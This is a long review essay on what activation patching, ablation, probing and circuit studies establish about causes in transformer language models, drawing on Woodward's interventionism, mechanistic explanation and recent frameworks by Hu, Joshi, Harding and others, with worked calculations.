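# What Patching, Ablation and Circuit Studies Establish: Philosophers' Assessments of Causal Claims in Mechanistic Interpretability

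## Methods, terms and the philosophical background

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining, and often altering, its internal parts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. In individual studies, researchers usually claim much less. They report that a behaviour depends on a particular part of the network, and may also report what that part does or how to change the behaviour by acting on it. Philosophers of science, and machine-learning researchers who borrow their tools, have recently begun to ask whether the experiments support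 such claims.

### From tokens to logits

The language models in these studies are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far.

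Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which operate in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from them, applies one more linear transformation, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. One part of the head determines which positions it copies from, and another determines what it copies. At the final word of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", for example, a head might put most of its weight on "Mary" and add something to the stream that favours "Mary" as the next word. An MLP layer works on each position separately, passing the vector through a bank of simple units called neurons, typically four times as many as the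 vector has entries. Elhage and colleagues mostly left MLP layers out of the small models they analysed because they had had much less success in understanding them.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives the probability of each possible next token. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so only the differences between logits matter. Because the residual stream is a sum, each head or layer adds to those differences directly, apart from a rescaling step. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore treat logit differences as the natural unit for measuring what a component contributes.

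### The methods

To build a probe, a researcher records a network's internal activity on many inputs and trains a small classifier on the recordings to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. Probing does not change the network. The other methods are interventions, in which the researcher changes one part of the system from outside to see what else changes.

In an ablation, the researcher switches off a component by setting its activity to zero or to its average over a dataset, then measures the change in behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda think using the average is slightly better motivated, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. In activation patching, the researcher copies a component's activity from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in output. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models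 recover from corrupted inputs, applies this technique layer by layer.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. They usually look for one by patching components one at a time and keeping those that affect the behaviour. They can then test the circuit by patching everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Kevin Wang and colleagues found a much-studied circuit of attention heads that completes sentences like the one about John and Mary.

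Steering and model editing are meant to change a model's behaviour. To steer a model, a researcher adds a direction, such as a vector she associates with honesty, to its internal activity during a run. To edit a model, she changes its weights so that it gives a different answer on a specific matter. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, class both as applications of localisation, and point out that finding where an ability is located does not require understanding the components that implement it.

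These methods all require dividing the network into parts, and the obvious divisions can be poor ones. In Bereska and Gavves's example, a single neuron may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents the model's activity as a few active features from a large set, and treat the features as the parts. Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational. Sparse autoencoders can suggest which concepts a component encodes, but researchers must intervene on a feature to show that the model's output depends on it.

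### A patching calculation

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted one). It takes three runs. In the clean run the researcher stores the activity of the model's components. In the corrupted run she records the output. In the patched run she feeds in the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one component's activity with the value she stored from the clean run. For each run she computes the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The share of the clean behaviour that the patch recovers is then

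recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching one component. The recovered share is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this component closes half the gap between the two runs. The score is 0 for no recovery and 1 for full recovery. The researcher repeats the patched run for every head or layer of interest and plots the scores.

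The recovered share of one half depends on the scale. If Paris and Rome were the only possible answers, the same three logit differences would give Paris probabilities of about 98, 12 and 73 per cent, and the recovered share measured in probabilities would be about 0.71. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits here because a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending only on the starting probability.

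The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which uses a close variant of the formula, notes. A patched value of 5 would give 1.17, and a patched value of −3 would give −0.17. A negative score means that the component's clean activity makes the answer worse. A patch can also raise the score without restoring any knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. If it damages the model so badly that the model favours neither city, the logit difference rises from −2 to 0 and the formula returns one third. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive and advise looking at the two logits separately.

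Researchers also run the experiment in the other direction, copying corrupted activity into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the version in the example denoising. A component can pass one test and fail the other, because denoising tests whether its clean activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether that activity is necessary to maintain it.

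### Causes as what changes under intervention

Philosophers had a theory of such experiments before transformers existed. In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward proposed that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in the circumstances at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. But if someone sets the dial by hand, without regard to the pressure, the reading no longer predicts a storm. Computer scientists who follow Judea Pearl write this intervention with a "do" operator. The probability of a storm given do(reading = low) is the same as the ordinary probability of a storm.

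Y can change after someone changes X even if X does not cause Y. For example, patients given a useless drug may recover faster because being treated has a placebo effect. Woodward therefore puts four conditions on an intervention. It must take over completely from whatever normally fixes X. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, which excludes the placebo case. It must not itself result from something that affects Y by another route, which excludes an experimenter who watches the pressure and sets the dial to match. And it must not change the other causes of Y, those not on the path through X.

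Critics have long objected that this account is circular, because intervening on a thing means causing it to change. Defenders usually concede that the account does not reduce causation to something else, but deny that the circularity is vicious. They argue that checking whether an experiment counts as an intervention on X requires causal knowledge about the experiment, but no prior knowledge of whether X causes Y. That seems enough for anyone interested in what an experiment supports.

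Neural networks suit this theory ideally in one respect. When X is the activity of a particular head, overwriting that activity comes close to meeting all four conditions by construction, because the earlier layers no longer determine its value and everything else stays the same until the change reaches it. Neuroscientists have no intervention this clean. The patched run in the example shows a causal effect in Woodward's sense, because setting the component to its clean value, with the corrupted prompt as the background circumstances, raises the logit difference by 3.

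Causal claims are harder to establish when X is supposed to be a piece of information. A head's activity may depend on the landmark, the language of the prompt and the kind of sentence, and overwriting that activity can change the information about all three. The output may then change for a reason the researcher didn't intend to test, as in the placebo case. Patching with well-matched prompts partly solves this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to vary only the landmark, or with "Il Colosseo è dentro" to vary the language and keep the landmark. A positive result concerns only what differs between the two prompts.

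Woodward's account also counts omissions and the prevention of interference as causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, since the plant would have lived had he watered it. By the same standard, an attention head that only keeps another head from interfering is a cause of the correct answer. An intervention that changes the output therefore shows that a component is causally relevant, but it does not show the component's causal role, which is the operation it performs in producing the answer.

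### Mechanisms and their parts

Philosophers turn to mechanistic explanation for that further question. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the best-known definition in 2000, on which a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce certain changes from a starting condition to a final one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), Craver, Tabery and Illari prefer a looser version without the regularity requirement, so a mechanism may work only once. Under either version, an explanation has to name the parts, say what they do and show how their arrangement produces the phenomenon. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power does none of this, since it only restates the phenomenon.

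In their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies scientists use to reverse-engineer a system. Decomposition breaks the system's overall behaviour into simpler operations, and localisation assigns those operations to parts. Interpretability researchers similarly split a task, such as completing the sentence about Mary, into steps and look for heads that carry them out. But localisation is a working assumption that sometimes fails, because the components of a mechanism can be spread across the system.

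Craver worked out the standards for mechanistic explanations in neuroscience. In 2011, he and David Kaplan proposed that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. The model need not include every detail. But a list of the twenty attention heads whose ablation hurts performance is not yet a mechanistic explanation on this standard, even if every entry is correct, because it leaves out what the heads do and how they work together.

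Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* also offers a test for whether something belongs to a mechanism. As The Brains Blog's *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises it, a component must be a part of the whole, and the two must be mutually manipulable, meaning that an ideal intervention on the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and an ideal intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes the part. The second intervention matters because many things are necessary for a behaviour without belonging to its mechanism. Stopping a person's heart will end her work on a crossword, but switching her to another quiet task would barely affect her heart, so the heart is not part of the mechanism for solving crosswords. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 is somewhat similar. Zhang and Nanda note that it strongly affects the output whatever the task, so an ablation test alone would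 put it in every circuit.

For a network, the test would require that ablating a head changes how well the model completes the sentence, and that giving the model such sentences instead of another task changes what the head does. The second requirement is easy to meet because nearly every activation in a transformer, even in the first MLP layer, changes with the prompt. The test is therefore informative only if the researcher requires a change that depends on the task and not merely on the words.

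Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini argued in 2017 that the interventions required by the mutual manipulability test are impossible, because an ideal intervention changes one variable independently of the other, and nobody can do that with a whole and its part. Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, objected that if mutual manipulability is read as a claim about what the relation between levels is, it makes that relation symmetrical, whereas explanation runs only from the parts to the whole.

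In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich answered the first line of criticism by separating what a component is from how one identifies it. They now hold that a component is something that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. They keep a refined form of the test, matched interlevel experiments, as a way to gather evidence that something is a component. The revision suits neural networks rather well, since a transformer has a definite input and output and every component lies on a path between them. Mueller and colleagues reach a similar view from statistics. They call the components mediators and measure each one by how much the output changes when the researcher sets that component to a different value.

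### Who the assessors are

Several philosophers now apply these ideas to interpretability. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, argue that interventions give better evidence than probes. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook connect the field with the literature on mechanistic explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), from the philosophy and computer science departments of the University of Copenhagen, doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. They think the right division depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control.

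Zhang, Nanda, Heimersheim, Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Maxime Méloux and Aleksandar Makelov are all machine-learning researchers. Geiger's group developed causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. Williams and colleagues cite papers by Méloux and Makelov among the significant critiques of the field. Critics and practitioners overlap here. Nanda, for example, co-wrote the 2021 framework for transformer circuits and later both of the guides to patching and its pitfalls.

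## Identifying which causal claim a study makes

Before judging whether a study's evidence is good enough, a reader has to settle which claim it is evidence for. Suppose a researcher patches an attention head while a model completes the sentence about John and Mary, sees the answer change, and writes that the head "encodes the recipient's name and moves it to the end of the sentence". This could mean that the name can be read from the head's activity, that the answer depends on the head, that the computation happens in this head and nowhere else, or that the head copies names. Her experiment supports only the claim that the answer depends on the head.

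### Six claims

Nearly every conclusion in this literature makes at least one of the following claims, and many sentences make several at once.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | Common weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | "The name is decodable from layer 9" | A probe that predicts the property on new inputs and beats a sensible baseline | A label based on a few hand-picked examples |
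| Causal relevance | "The head affects the answer" | An intervention that changes the behaviour more than matched control interventions do | Probe accuracy |
| Localisation | "These heads are where the model finds the name" | Tests that the behaviour fails without the part, survives with little else, and that other behaviours are mostly unaffected | One ablation or patch that changes the answer |
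| Causal role | "The head copies the name" | Successful predictions that follow from this operation and not from rival ones | An ablation effect plus readable information |
| Organisation | "Head A tells head B which name to ignore" | Interventions on the connection, with measurements of what passes along it | A list of parts that each matter |
| Control | "Adding this direction makes the model refuse" | The intended change on new inputs, compared with other methods, with side effects measured | A few successful examples, or a localisation result |

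A presence claim isn't causal. It belongs in the table because researchers so often use it to support a claim that is.

An intervention effect on its own can also mislead, because some components, such as GPT-2's first MLP layer, matter whatever the task. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on models' explanations of their own decisions, therefore calls for controls specific to the variable under test. To link a head to names, for example, a researcher needs a control aimed at names. An ablation that has no effect doesn't show that a component is irrelevant, either. If two heads can each produce the answer alone, removing just one changes nothing, so the test misses both. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller 2024) traces this problem to the counterfactual theory of causation behind such tests.

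In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose scoring localisation on necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of the sentences correctly. It completes 27 per cent after a researcher ablates five heads, and 72 per cent when she replaces the activity of everything except those heads. The necessity score is 1 − 27/90 = 0.7, and the sufficiency score is 72/90 = 0.8. Specificity is the ablation's effect on this task divided by its total effect on this task and a set of control tasks. If the ablation lowers accuracy by 63 points on this task and by a total of 7 points across the controls, the specificity score is 63/70 = 0.9. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to run the necessity and sufficiency tests on equally large random sets of components. They concede that any threshold for success may be arbitrary.

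Researchers are most tempted to make this substitution with claims about causal role. Evidence that a head matters and that the name can be decoded from it does not establish that the head copies the name. The head might instead supply grammatical context that lets a later head do the copying, and the model might not use the name the first head carries.

Claims about organisation can fail even when each link in a proposed chain is real. Mueller notes that dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. Changing head A can change head B, and changing head B can change the answer, even though changing A does not change the answer. This happens if, for example, A only switches B between two states that favour "Mary" equally.

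Claims about control are somewhat separate from the other causal claims. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. For control, they ask for improvement over a baseline, a check on other capabilities and, for stronger support, tests of robustness and persistence. An intervention can pass these tests without anyone knowing the mechanism, and a feature can remain useful for control after its mechanistic interpretation has failed. Barez and colleagues add that a validated mechanism does not guarantee control.

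### Hu and colleagues' principles

A similar sequence emerges from the history of neuroscience, where researchers met many of the same problems in studying brains. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw five principles from this history, all subject to the condition that every inference depends on how the researcher took the measurement. In the Eiffel Tower example, the recovered share depended on whether it was measured in logits or probabilities. Hu and colleagues treat the choice of method and metric as part of the evidence.

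They then ask researchers to treat their choice of which kind of part to study as a hypothesis. Someone who looks for important neurons will tend to explain the behaviour in terms of neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode task variables from the population's activity after excluding the individually selective neurons, so a search for selective neurons would have missed much of the organisation. Single units are sometimes the right choice, though, since researchers have also found readable units in artificial networks that change the output when manipulated. They recommend looking one level up or down to check whether the wider population also carries the information, or whether a few units suffice for what looked like a population effect.

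Their next principle separates information that is present in a system from information that the system uses. Researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object. To test for use, a researcher can remove or change the information and check whether later activity or behaviour changes as expected.

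Experiments on zebra finches illustrate the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Suddenly silencing a particular song region of the brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but when the region is permanently destroyed, the singing suffers and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed areas downstream, so its effect did not isolate what the region itself does. Similarly, in language models, later components partly compensate for an ablated head, by an amount that varies from input to input. Hu and colleagues say that to establish a role, a researcher should state the operation in advance and derive from it where and when an effect should appear, which quantities should change, and which should stay nearly the same.

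Showing how a system's parts are organised takes several perturbations. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. If experimenters briefly silence one side, the activity pattern recovers soon afterwards, but if they silence both, it does not recover by the end of the wait. Each result alone would fit more than one arrangement, but together they support the claim that there are two partly redundant modules, either of which can restore the other.

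The last principle is to look for what stays constant. Researchers have found that the algorithm a circuit implements can stay much the same across training, tasks and model sizes while the particular heads change. Separately trained sparse autoencoders may also find different features that occupy the same subspaces. The stable finding is then the algorithm or the subspace, and the researcher should go back and ask whether heads or features were the right parts to study. For this reason Hu and colleagues call their procedure recursive and warn against using it as a checklist. Researchers can use it to decide what to ask next, but it includes no rule for how much evidence is enough to settle the question.

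### Joshi and colleagues' three rungs

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the kind of evidence they require. They use Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are associations in observed data, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. This rule rests on a theorem, recounted in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), that for almost all causal models observational data do not determine the effects of interventions or the answers to counterfactuals.

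Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Let h be the activity at some layer and y the response.

- An association holds if p(y | h) differs from p(y). The researcher may then say that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer represents or computes refusal.
- An intervention sets h to a chosen value h′ and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y). If they differ, she may say that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. She may not say that she has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals.
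- A counterfactual concerns one prompt on which a jailbreak worked. It asks which h′ would have made the model refuse that prompt, and the answer supports a claim about that run only.

Evidence from the right rung can still be consistent with several answers. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, a patching experiment may show that one set of heads can restore a behaviour when another set, which the researcher never patched, could do so equally well. This interventional evidence supports calling the first set "a circuit", but not yet "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the rival hypotheses that their experiments cannot distinguish.

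In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each method with the rung suggested by the claim's verbs. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent allowed a reading stronger than the method supports. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because they described patching results with words such as "performs" or "the circuit", and 12.4 per cent of all claims were two rungs too high. Claims in abstracts were no more overstated than those in the rest of the papers.

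These figures are shaky. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original classification under human oversight, and when seven models repeated it with fixed instructions, the share of overstated claims ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. Agreement on the strength of the wording fell below the threshold the researchers had set beforehand. The researchers also scored "may encode" as "encodes". The pilot makes it plausible that loose causal wording is common but, as the researchers stress, it does not show that the underlying findings are wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers for another part of the problem, assumptions that authors leave unstated.

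### Where the two schemes part

The most obvious disagreement is over the word "represents". Hu and colleagues call information represented if it is decodable, and treat whether the model uses it as a separate question. Joshi and colleagues deny that decodability shows representation. A probe that reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy would therefore justify the claim "layer 12 represents sentiment" on Hu and colleagues' usage but not on Joshi and colleagues'. Both groups would agree about the probe's result, so a reader can usually take such a claim to mean "sentiment is decodable from layer 12".

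"Encodes" is worse, because Joshi and colleagues classify it inconsistently. They put it on the top rung in the codebook for their pilot but on the bottom rung in their checklist for practitioners. They also class interchange interventions, which swap part of the activity between runs on two inputs, as interventional in the codebook and counterfactual in the checklist.

A more serious difficulty is that Joshi and colleagues' top rung holds very different claims, including that a component was necessary on a particular input, that a circuit is unique, and that a head computes something. A researcher could know that the model would have answered "John" on a given prompt without a certain head and still not know what operation the head performs. Hu and colleagues do better here, because they give role and organisation separate principles. But none of their principles directly requires a researcher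 to rule out a rival circuit that fits the same data, which is the main strength of Joshi and colleagues' scheme. Hu and colleagues also have no separate principle for control, and treat steering as one more way to show relevance. Joshi and colleagues count control as an intervention effect and ask separately whether it carries over to new conditions.

It is also unclear how hard counterfactuals are to answer for a neural network. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), answering them takes a fully specified causal model. Nobody has such a model of a patient, who can't both take and not take the same drug on the same day. But a researcher who has a network's weights can rerun the same prompt with only one activation changed. Nothing hidden seems to be left to infer, apart from any randomness in choosing the output token. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching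 lacks the structural model that counterfactuals need, but they leave open when patching and counterfactuals coincide in transformers. Their worry is stronger when the variable is a concept like honesty, because the weights don't come with a model of how such concepts are realised and interact. An alternative abstract on the conference page for their paper, *Position*, confusingly describes counterfactuals as predictions about unseen examples. Whether such predictions hold is a question about generalisation, which arises for all six claims.

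### Three published claims

Kramár and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models in production, report that "probes fail to generalise". Joshi and colleagues single this paper out for wording that matches its evidence, which is the performance of linear probes on the model's activity. This is a presence claim limited in scope. A probe that can read information under some conditions cannot read it under others. The information may still be present, since a different probe might find it, and the result does not show whether Gemini uses it.

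The other two claims come from the abstract of Quirke (2026), *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a study of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One is that in Qwen "a strongly decodable operation direction also failed to steer the generated answer". This reports that a presence claim held and a control claim failed. Quirke gave the model problems such as (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c, found the average direction in its activity that separates the inner addition from the inner subtraction, and added that direction while the model wrote its answer. He counted how often the model gave the answer that belongs to the other operation, and compared this with the results for random directions of equal size. He also required the intervention to have measurably changed the output, so that one too weak to have any effect would not count as a failure. The same test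 on Llama did not meet his conditions, and he draws no conclusion from it.

The remaining claim is that the attention heads Quirke tested "did not produce clean computation transfer". This is a negative claim about causal role, specifically about whether a head's activity carries an operation such as addition in a form that works in another prompt. Qwen's results on clock-time arithmetic show that a lot of weaker evidence can accumulate without supporting a claim of transfer. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5, while the largest drop on any control task was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activity over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Across Qwen's tasks, Quirke could also identify the type of task from the selected heads with 77 to 91 per cent accuracy. These results are good evidence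 of relevance and presence, and some evidence of localisation.

He then copied the head's activity from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. In the control, where the source prompt asked for the same computation as the target, the corresponding score rose by 1.338. Since the score rose even when the computation was the same, the patch had moved broad information about the prompt and nothing specific to addition.

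Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. His method does detect some transferable states that earlier researchers had found, although in a different setting, where the target prompt did not specify the task. The result therefore counts against portable operations in these heads, but it does not rule out a head that contributes to addition only in combination with the rest of its own prompt.

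## Testing whether a model uses the information it encodes

A probe may pick up regularities that the network ignores. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. As Hu and colleagues advise, testing whether a network uses information requires changing that information.

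### What behaviour and probes leave open

Millière and Buckner (2024) start with behaviour. A language model that answers a question correctly may have seen the question and its answer in training. Deep networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when the labels are random, so they treat memorisation as the null hypothesis. They don't think memorisation accounts for everything language models do, but ruling it out doesn't reveal how a model reaches its answers. Saying that a model "only predicts the next token" or "only multiplies matrices" doesn't reveal this either. Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the re-description fallacy, because it restates what the system does when the dispute is about its causal organisation.

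Probes at least examine the network's internal states, but besides the pond problem, they can pick up spurious correlations. Attention weights have a similar weakness. A head that puts most of its weight on a word seems to be processing that word, yet researchers can disable many heads with little visible effect. In both cases, Millière and Buckner doubt that the evidence is strong enough to disconfirm a false hypothesis.

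A targeted intervention is a harder test because the hypothesis predicts a specific result. If a model uses the information that a noun is plural, changing that information should push the verb towards the singular. Millière and Buckner require that the change in behaviour fit the hypothesis and that it can't be explained as disruption from unfamiliar activity. They think simple ablation is poorly suited to this test because information is usually spread over many units that also carry other information. They prefer edits that target the information itself.

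Millière and Buckner cite a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas that used texts about pouring liquids between beakers. In one text somebody drains the first beaker, and in another somebody drains the second. The researchers took the model's activity for the first text and replaced the part belonging to the second beaker's description with the corresponding part from the other text. No text had produced this combination, but it should correspond to two empty beakers. After the splice, the model's continuations were not always consistent with two empty beakers, but they were more often than its continuations of either original text. The same splice failed in a network with random weights, which makes it less likely that the splice itself supplied the information. Millière and Buckner call the evidence tentative, and the domain was very narrow.

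They also discuss attention heads that continue repeated sequences and a small network that learned modular addition. They see all this work as a search for causal abstractions, in which researchers make matching changes to a network and to a simple algorithm and check whether the two still agree.

They are more doubtful about sparse autoencoders, though they grant that these have the advantage of producing millions of reusable features, including ones nobody thought to probe for. The field has no established measure of feature quality, so researchers can't easily tell whether the model's computation involves the features. Researchers often have another language model label the features automatically. A label may fit the inputs that activate a feature most strongly but mislead about the rest, which gives an illusion of understanding.

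The chapter closes with general limitations of interventionist methods. They usually need full access to a model's weights, which companies often withhold from academics and regulators. They can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a systematic search for features in Claude would take more than training the model had. Finally, interventions may create interpretability illusions of their own, through spurious features or causal dependencies. The chapter gives this last problem only a sentence, though it seems the most serious one for the chapter's argument, which recommends interventions on the ground that probes too easily give misleading results.

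### Harding's criteria

Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* describes in much more detail what a good intervention would have to do. In one hypothetical example, BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. To evaluate this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech and to get it wrong.

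Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activity a representation. Harding means something that helps to explain how a system succeeds or fails at a task. She takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science:

- **Information.** The pattern of activity carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

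She offers these as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

Probes can establish the information condition. The mutual information between the property Z and the activity h is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity is known. A probe's expected loss is never smaller than this remaining uncertainty. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so if a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activity carries at least 0.8 bits about number.

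Meeting this condition still falls far short of representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, although no cognitive system is involved.

Harding proposes testing whether a model uses a property it encodes with what she calls an ablate intervention. Unlike ordinary ablation, it leaves the component running and only makes one property harder to read from the component's activity. Nobody knows how the later layers read that property, so Harding trains many probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the intervention to make every successful probe less certain about the property. She suggests using only linear probes, and only the smallest ones that can read the property, although she treats both restrictions as open to revision.

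The intervention must also leave the results of probes for other properties roughly unchanged, a requirement she calls the control condition. Suppose a researcher removes information about number from BERT's activity on "The man with the children [blank] at us", and BERT then assigns equal probability to "waves" and "wave". This could mean that BERT was using number, but if the edit also scrambled the information about which word depends on which, the lost syntax could explain the result instead.

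Even when both conditions are met, the output has to get worse in the expected way. In an example suggested by one of Harding's referees, a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent before the intervention. If it gives each 50 per cent afterwards, that is evidence that it was using grammatical number. If it instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its performance may have suffered, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

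Researchers test for misrepresentation with a correct intervention, which shifts the activity until the probes' output matches the true value and leaves other properties unchanged. If BERT misclassified the waltz sentence as ungrammatical because this activity misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, shifting the activity towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

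Activation patching can't always replace this test. A patch gives the component its state from another input, but explaining an error requires the state the component would have if it represented the original input correctly. These two states match only if the component represents the other input correctly and the inputs differ in no other relevant way.

Harding admits that no experiment fully meets her conditions. Researchers can train only so many probes and control for only so many properties. Some properties are also too closely correlated to change separately, and she says it may then be indeterminate which one the activity represents. She treats her interventions as ideals that experiments approximate, so the evidence for representation comes in degrees.

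The misrepresentation condition is the most contested of the three. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts nearly the same information condition and a similar use condition, but rejects the misrepresentation condition because representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. That reason seems correct, if limited, since a network can represent a noun correctly and still fail because a later layer mishandles it. The paper also argues that tying representation to a task is unsuitable for a general account.

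*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds a role for misrepresentation in a small network that compares pairs of faces. One part of the network carries information about whether two faces show the same expression, and the network uses this information to choose its output. When the network gives a wrong label, it is natural to say that this part misrepresents the faces as showing the same expression, which may help explain the mistake. Whether or not misrepresentation belongs in a definition of representation, it is worth trying to correct what the part encodes, because we can predict which errors this should fix.

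### Erasing and flipping a relative clause

Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, is an earlier attempt at this kind of intervention. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues used it to study sentences such as "The skater that the officers love is happy". To choose "is" over "are", a reader has to recognise that the verb lies outside the relative clause "that the officers love" and agrees with "skater". They asked whether BERT also uses information about the clause's boundary to choose the verb form.

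The method runs as follows.

1. Record BERT's activity at one layer for words inside and outside relative clauses, and train a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activity.
2. Remove the part of every activity vector that lies along this direction, so that the probe can no longer distinguish the two groups. This is projection onto the probe's nullspace.
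3. Train a new probe on what remains. It finds another direction, at right angles to the first, if the information is stored in more than one way. Remove that too, and repeat.
4. Run the rest of the network on the reduced vectors. If its performance suffers, the network was probably using the information.

Ravfogel and colleagues stopped at eight directions out of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base. Stopping too early leaves information behind, while continuing to the end would select the entire space. They also changed the last step. Instead of erasing the information, they altered the vector at the verb's position to encode "inside the clause" or "outside the clause". If h_N is what remains of the vector h after all eight removals, and each w is one of the directions with length 1, then

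h(inside) = h_N + α Σ |w · h| w

h(outside) = h_N − α Σ |w · h| w

The number α sets the strength of the change, and the researchers used 4. If a verb outside the clause has a value of −2 along one direction, that value becomes +8 in the "inside" version and −8 in the "outside" version. Everything at right angles to the eight directions stays the same.

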